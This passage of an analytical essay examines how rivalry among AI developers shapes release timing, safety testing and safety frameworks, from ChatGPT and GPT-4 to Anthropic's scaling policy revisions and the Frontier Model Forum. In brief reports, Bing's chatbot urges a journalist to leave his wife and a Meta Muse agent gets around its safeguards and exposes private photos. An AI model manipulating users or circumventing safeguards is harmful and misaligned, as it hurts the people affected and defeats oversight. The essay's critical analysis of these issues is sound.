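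OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, which it had been preparing for release since August. ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's business customers were already using. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and published much less safety testing for it than it later did for GPT-4.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic had given up a possible head start in what became an enormous market. It had not publicised its decision to hold Claude back, so its rivals had little chance to respond with similar restraint.

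### Google's code red, Bing and Bard

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) explains that management worried people would use ChatGPT instead of Google's search engine. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Google also asked its two founders for help. All three articles rely on the New York Times, so they don't corroborate one another.

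The New York Times also described an internal Google presentation in January 2023. It included a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether AI products were fair and ethical, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept in a release. The presentation is the most direct evidence in the case that a rival's launch affected safety review as well as product plans.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

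Both launches went wrong quickly. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to Bing as much as to the mistake, so the fall is weak evidence that investors punish carelessness.

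Bing's chatbot produced hostile replies in some long conversations. In one, it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ten days after launching the chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. A month later, Bloomberg reported, citing employees and internal documents, that a Google AI ethics manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. The manager responded that she had passed the concerns to senior leaders, who had decided on a limited, experimental launch.

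Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, but ChatGPT made waiting look riskier than making mistakes in public. Those mistakes were mostly just embarrassing, because neither chatbot could do much beyond answering questions. The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the same companies would behave if they thought a failure could ruin them.

### OpenAI's study of its own effect on the race

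OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model on 14 March 2023, discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model before launch, though another version of the text gives eight months.

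The company also asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. Based on its recent releases, OpenAI noted that quiet publicity may do little to reduce acceleration when a product offers something new that is easy to use. ChatGPT, which was presented as a modest preview, is a good example.

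OpenAI launched GPT-4 without delaying it a further six months. It said the launch balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. The GPT-4 system card does not give the size of the predicted effects, and OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, so an outsider can't tell how much safety the delay might have added.

OpenAI might have kept its lead even if it had delayed GPT-4 by six months. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for almost a year, so OpenAI would still have been first if rivals had kept to the same schedule. It would have lost revenue, and it could not have known in March 2023 how far behind the others were. But a company that overestimates its rivals can end up racing mostly because of its own expectations.

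The six months are also an incomplete measure of how carefully OpenAI tested the model, because part of the public had already used an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that Bing had been running it for five weeks.

The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and the final version, so even a long testing period left this question about loss of control partly unanswered.

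Competition had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld details of how it built the training dataset, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*). This is stronger evidence than an unnamed employee's account because the company gave the reason itself. The omission also left rivals with less information for judging OpenAI's precautions.

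### The response to DeepSeek's R1

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI also evaluated how the model might affect international stability. It found that the most likely effect abroad was greater demand for competing products. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one such product, R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests and cost much less to use.

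On 27 January, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said his company would bring some releases forward. Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini and offered it to free users of ChatGPT.

The release of o3-mini is weak evidence that OpenAI hurried its response, even though the response looks hurried. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had already said that outside safety researchers had tested o3-mini and that OpenAI planned to release it in about two weeks. Altman's remark about other releases is better evidence, although it does not show whether OpenAI shortened any tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February with a safety document, dated the same day, that described the company's evaluations before deployment as extensive (OpenAI, 2025).

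Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to DeepSeek's R1 by arguing for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Developers can thus respond to a rival's advance by trying to slow the rival down, which doesn't require cutting their own safety work but does little to build trust.

### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the work, who also described the tests as less thorough. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says these sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers and mentions DeepSeek as a source of pressure.

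OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Within a week of the report, it also published a revised safety framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

The report's eight sources are a reason to take it seriously, but they may have seen only parts of the process, and nobody outside can check their account. Published documents are firmer evidence of some testing times. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the time developers gave outside evaluators with the standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

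| Model or standard | Time | What the time covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | OpenAI's safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model | OpenAI's system card |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Days | Tests by staff and outside groups | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | One week | Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic's documents, cited by Charnock and colleagues |
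| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | One week or less | Access for outside evaluators | Anthropic's documents, cited by Charnock and colleagues |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days | Most model evaluations | Published standard |

The figure for GPT-4 includes work to make the model safer, while the figures for Claude cover only visits by outsiders, so the table does not show a fall from six months to one week. Comparing Claude with the code is fairer, and one working week is a quarter of the code's minimum, but the code did not exist when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.

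Developers can also publish documentation late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, in a version it regarded as experimental, and published the model card, a summary of the model's properties and safety tests, about three weeks later. Until then, rivals and customers had little except Google's word to judge the model by, though the delay does not prove that Google tested late or too little.

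*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. This is a useful measure of what developers leave out, but it doesn't show that disclosure has declined over time. The same study found extensive safety sections in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which was released into a very competitive market.

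Long tests are hard to fit into the current market, where the median leader on Epoch AI's index has held first place for only about seven weeks. The European minimum of 20 business days would take up more than half of that time, and a six-month test would last more than three times as long as the median lead.

These short leads do not show whether competition sped up development. Better training methods and more computing power would also produce frequent advances. OpenAI could have shortened its tests because it had automated them, or because a small update needs less testing than a new model. A developer with no rivals would still have a financial reason to release early.

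To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare safety work on similar models when rivals were close and when they were far behind. They would need to know the staff hours and computing power spent on each release, which developers do not routinely publish. Safety spending is just as hard to compare, and the 5% share in Gan's model is an assumption.

Google and OpenAI have both acknowledged that competition influences their release decisions or what they disclose, and outside evaluators have sometimes had very little time to test models. The broader claim that rivalry caused a general fall in safety work is plausible but unproven.

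### Shorter tests and faults that appear after release

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators would often find something useful if they had more time to test a model. With three weeks or less, they can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. They may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when they have just failed to bring it out.

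Better access can make up for some of the lost time. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words need fewer samples to get a precise result. Longer access also has a weakness, because the developer may change the model substantially before release and make the evaluators' results outdated. A week with the final model and good access could be more useful than a month with an early version through an ordinary chat window. But to find some hidden faults, evaluators need both time and access to the model's internals.

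The number and variety of tests also matter. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats the problem as one of estimating how often users will meet kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many animals belong to species missing from their samples. A classic solution, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once:

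chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once / number of tasks tested

Suppose testers run 10,000 tasks and see 20 kinds of failure exactly once each. The chance that the next task produces a new kind of failure is then about 0.2%. If users give the system 10 million tasks a day, about 20,000 of those tasks would initially involve failures that the testers had never seen.

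The formula gives the same result whether the 10,000 tasks took a day or six months, so automation can make a shorter test just as good. It does require the test tasks to resemble what users will do, though the paper extends its method to cases where they differ. The paper also calculates upper limits that remain valid whenever the developer stops testing, even if a company in a hurry keeps checking its results and stops at the first reassuring one.

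Bing illustrates both the problem and the strongest case for early release. After the launch, Microsoft reported that the chatbot could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in conversations of 15 or more questions. Users had found a fault that Microsoft had not dealt with before release, and the company could limit it within days. Longer internal testing might have missed the fault if testers had kept their conversations short.

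This method of learning works when the damage is small and the developer can change or withdraw the product. It is much less attractive for an agent that could copy itself elsewhere or break into other companies' systems. Releasing a model to a few users first would keep some of the benefit, though a small group will miss rare faults.

### Zuckerberg's argument that the market rewards safety

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the idea that competition makes developers neglect safety. On 15 September 2026 he wrote that developers have a strong incentive to align their models with users' intentions, because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the post alongside a similar view from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who calls the choice between speed and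 safety a false one.

Zuckerberg also pointed to legal liability and supported using independent evaluators, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He expects trust to become one of the main differences between competing products. *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* (Hindustan Times) reports that he argued companies that neglect alignment will fall behind. The liability point has some force coming from Meta, which had recently faced several lawsuits unrelated to AI.

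His main example is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can send emails and make payments through a user's other apps. In April 2026 Meta postponed its release to make it more secure, without asking rivals to wait, and launched it on 8 September. The delay evidently did not ruin Muse's chances, since the app reached the top of Apple's App Store and OpenAI responded with a competing product called Dots (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). A developer can sometimes spend several extra months on safety and still win customers, a possibility that the models with a single decisive finish line exclude.

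Despite the extra months, staff were still finding serious flaws in the week of the launch, according to a Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). In one test, an agent got around its safeguards and exposed an employee's private photos. A Meta vice president said the product had reached the "minimum bar" for release.

People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by 18 November. Internal posts seen by Reuters described messages apparently meant for other people, including bank balances that did not belong to the employee who received them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Employees feared that Muse was mixing up accounts, but the posts do not prove that it was, or show how often ordinary users received such messages.

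The downloads suggest that a product can grow very quickly before customers know enough about its faults to reject it. Most of the evidence was in posts that only Meta's employees could read. Customers could still leave as they learn about the faults, so the downloads do not refute Zuckerberg.

Customers also have less reason to punish a developer for harm that falls on someone else. A user may stop using an agent that makes bad purchases, but keep one that does its work well and occasionally exposes a stranger's data. Liability could make the developer pay for that harm if the stranger finds out and can trace it to the agent.

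## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Zuckerberg expects customers and courts to keep developers careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also made public promises about when they would slow down or strengthen their safeguards. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival. Since then, all three companies have published promises that weaken if their rivals are careless. A company can often keep such a promise without slowing down.

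### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on AGI could become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first.

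OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not appoint anyone to estimate that chance or to judge whether a project was safety-conscious, so the decision rests with OpenAI.

Such a promise could make a race much safer if rivals believed it. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader skimps on safety because a hostile runner-up might overtake it. A runner-up that is content for the leader to win removes that threat, so the leader can take every precaution.

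However, the promise suits a race with one obvious front-runner. When the lead changes every few weeks, several companies could meet the two-year condition at once, and each could believe it will finish first. OpenAI also remained free to race against any project it considered unsafe, and rivals rarely agree about which of them is safe.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

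There is no public sign that OpenAI ever invoked the clause, and it is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five principles without repeating the promise or mentioning the Charter, and in June OpenAI (2026) said those five guide its work. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

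Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He doesn't say what would trigger this, and his statement doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a rival finish first. His new principles are also in tension with the old promise. He wants to stop a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but when a company joins the front-runner, fewer independent projects remain.

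### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's directors once discussed a merger with a safety-minded competitor, but for other reasons. They talked to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, in the days after they dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023.

The best evidence comes from the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist and a director at the time of the events he describes. He recalls a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge, which he opposed. He does not know whether Helen Toner, another director, contacted Anthropic or Anthropic contacted her.

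Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger with OpenAI, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* adds that he remembered the other directors as more supportive than he was, and that the talks ended over "practical obstacles". Toner disputes his account. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the talks took place, but weaker evidence of what each participant wanted.

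Nothing in these accounts suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was close to AGI or that they were applying the Charter. But the episode shows how hard the Charter's promise might be to keep. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, which it did within days. A board that told the same employees to stop competing and help a rival might well have faced a similar revolt.

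### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules linking levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. It placed its Claude 2 at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

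A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's files from theft by criminals, and could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to make it cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could meet these standards for them, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

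Anthropic measured a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models. It reasoned that otherwise each company could excuse its own risks by pointing to the others, and the result would be a race to the bottom. If other models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

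Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for further safeguards) without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. This largely reversed the 2023 rule.

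Even people who followed Anthropic closely disagreed about what it had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him that way. They had talked about revising it as they learned more, not because a competitor was less careful. The text supports Karnofsky, at least from 2024, but the reservation was in a footnote, and people who had heard only the promise would not have known about it.

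The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the level 3 standard, it developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 and later described their cost as reasonable. That month it also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The company argued that the threats at this level did not depend on a few employees stealing a model. This is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

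A promise to pause at a threshold also gives a company a reason to find that it hasn't reached it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes this incentive in Anthropic's old policy. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of this. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

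### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so crossing one would not persuade other companies or governments to act. The American political climate had turned against regulation. And one company probably could not meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

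Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, so it was relaxing its promise based on what it expected rivals to do.

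The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It made three narrower commitments, the first two of which concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, this meant models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

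| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
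| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, points out that the policy doesn't say what happens if Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. He considers this the most likely case, and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better.

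The second commitment is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on all of the competitors, and a single secretive or careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each competitor, independently of the rest, it would have a 51% chance of getting it about all three of its closest competitors and a 33% chance for five.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an undisclosed excuse. If the company justifies a dangerous model partly by citing the danger from other companies, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve that reasoning. Anthropic must also publish risk reports every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version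 leaves out important evidence.

Later versions tightened some commitments and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to demand an outside review. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. Since version 3.1, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in situations the commitments do not cover, and it now adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, which makes such a pause more credible, but rivals can't plan around one that the company has only promised to consider.

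### The exceptions of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI scored models from low to critical on several kinds of danger. It would release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

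The April 2025 revision added an exception under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

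These conditions make the exception narrower than it sounds. The requirement to announce any change is especially useful because other companies would at least know. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. And if a very dangerous system were already available, almost any further release could seem to add little to the overall risk.

Google DeepMind published an exploratory Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the revision, it argued that some safeguards have much less value to society if only one company applies them, and said that whether it adopted the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar protections. Google DeepMind describes the problem honestly, but its exception is the least specific of the three because it does not specify how many companies must act or how similar their protections must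 be.

| Document | Promise to hold back | If rivals do not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI | No promise |
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind capability | The pledge still applies, except in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | May lower its requirements and must acknowledge the risk |
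| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards that rise with capability | Adoption may depend on other companies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No deployment without sufficient safeguards | May adjust its requirements under stated conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are careful | No promise to delay |

### What happens when both firms wait

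A conditional promise can still be a real commitment. In the earlier example, two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would lose 10 in a disaster. Firm A now announces a policy it can't break, and firm B can see what A does and respond.

| Firm A's policy | B's payoff if it holds back | B's payoff if it goes fast | B's best choice | A's resulting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 5 | 6.5 | Go fast | 0.5 |
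| Always go fast | 0.5 | 3 | Go fast | 3 |
| Do what B does | 5 | 3 | Hold back | 5 |

If A promises to hold back whatever B does, B takes advantage by going fast. If A instead promises to match B, B can no longer get ahead by going fast, so it holds back and both firms earn 5. Making the promise conditional protects the careful firm and gives its rival a reason to be careful too. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is sound to that extent, and an unconditional promise isn't always more responsible than a conditional one.

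If B adopts the same policy, each firm has promised to do what the other does. Both then keep their promises whether they both hold back or both go fast, and if they go fast, each can truthfully explain that it is only responding to the other. The two policies don't determine which outcome occurs.

The effect of a conditional safety promise depends on what a firm does before it has any evidence about its rival. Some promises say a firm will hold back *unless* it learns that its rival has not. Two firms with this clause start out careful and stay that way until one concludes that the other is not holding back. Other promises say a firm will hold back *once* it has strong evidence that its rival is doing so. If two firms with that clause start out fast, neither ever sees the evidence it is waiting for. OpenAI's 2025 exception is close to the first wording, and Anthropic's second commitment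 in version 3.0 is close to the second.

The first wording is safer but fragile. Suppose that each month, each of two firms has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has broken the rules, and that one such mistake ends restraint permanently. The chance that restraint survives a year is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29%. If better monitoring cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the chance of surviving the year rises to about 79%. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the danger has changed should help, and so would a way for firms to return to restraint after a mistake.

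The matching policy works in the table only because A cannot break it. Once B holds back, A could get 6.5 instead of 5 by going fast. But companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, and Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

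### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic also hoped its policy would make rivals more careful without any agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a race to the top, in which companies copy a rival's safety practices to win staff, customers or public trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible and then use market-like pressure to spread them. He stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

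The pressure works in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry. Competition for staff may be the strongest influence. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so readers can't check the claim.

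Safety frameworks are a better test, because companies have to publish them. Anthropic claims its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

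The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025. The idea had spread from one company to a dozen in about a year and a half, though many of the signatories had not kept even the promise to publish.

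It is less clear how much of this was Anthropic's doing. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had written its policy in the spirit of a framework by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Several governments were also working on their own proposals. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and Britain and South Korea organised the commitments in Seoul. Anthropic's example probably helped, because it is easier to ask a company for something a competitor has already done. But the governments' requests could have produced many of the same documents without it.

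Some of the results have lasted. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so a company can't simply drop its framework when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic also reports that some other companies have introduced bioweapons classifiers similar to its own.

The promises to stop have fared much worse. The Seoul text contains no exception for careless rivals, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published one within a year of signing, and Anthropic went further in 2026. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could argue that its exception is compatible with what it signed. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

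This pattern suggests that companies copy the safety measures that burden them least. Publishing a framework costs little and classifiers cost a moderate amount, but a company that pauses could lose its place at the front. Anthropic's commitment to copy a competitor's better safeguards has the same limit, since it applies only when the cost is no higher than the competitor's and does not necessarily justify a delay. Amodei's race to the top looks real for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, but there is little sign of it in promises to slow down.

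### Whether a leader speeds up its rivals

Amodei argues that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on the whole, and says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Holding back the first Claude in 2022 is one example.

In his reply to Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run the "race to the top", and so draws other companies into both races. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how safe the practices at the "top" are. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, rivals that copy them will still be unsafe, and they will reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

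He also doubts that Anthropic needs to lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic could stay level with its rivals or slightly behind them, keep much of its influence over their safety practices and put less pressure on them to hurry. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer, because neither man measures how much influence a company loses by coming second.

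In Gan's model, the arrival of a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. That company's example would have to lead all three companies to do five times as much safety work to bring the risk back to about where it was. This rough comparison depends on Gan's assumed inputs and ignores the possibility that the third company's staff and money would otherwise have gone to the other two.

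Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but sees a weakness in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices because they think doing so will help them fit in. The companies they turn down then get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, but the pressure on rivals could fade if those companies discovered that pay or the quality of the models mattered more.

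Amodei also promises in the essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the commitments in version 3.0, this promise does not depend on competitors. But Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he had been wrong, or why he would then stop. Amodei gives no threshold or test for that decision, so rivals would find it even harder to predict when Anthropic would stop than when OpenAI's two-year condition from 2018 would apply.

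## The Frontier Model Forum and the 2025 exchange of safety tests

Each company writes and revises its own safety framework, but rival developers also do some safety work together, much of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and tested each other's models. A few weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, but the two companies published their test results on the same day.

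### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to it.

The Forum shares information about risks, develops common practices and supports safety research. Its AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, started in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, about a twentieth of the pay package Meta used to hire one researcher from Apple.

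The Forum mostly publishes short technical papers. In early 2025 it published one on setting thresholds in safety frameworks and another on reporting tests for biological risks. Such papers can make companies' frameworks easier to compare.

### The White House commitments

Five days before the Forum's launch, the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. The Forum's members are now those same companies, except Inflection AI. The companies promised, among other things, to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, which the Forum's founders did by launching it.

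The commitments were to last until laws covered mostly the same issues, and several applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The administration set no penalties and appointed nobody to inspect the companies.

| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Test models internally and externally before release | Whether the company published results, but not how thorough the tests were |
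| Share information about risks with companies and governments | Whether it joined a forum, but not what it shared there |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Very little, unless a theft became public |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | Whether a reporting programme existed |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Whether labels or watermarks worked on samples |
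| Publish reports on models' abilities and limits | Whether the reports appeared and what they covered |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | Published research, but not its share of the budget |
| Build AI that helps with major social problems | Individual projects, but the promise set no standard for success |

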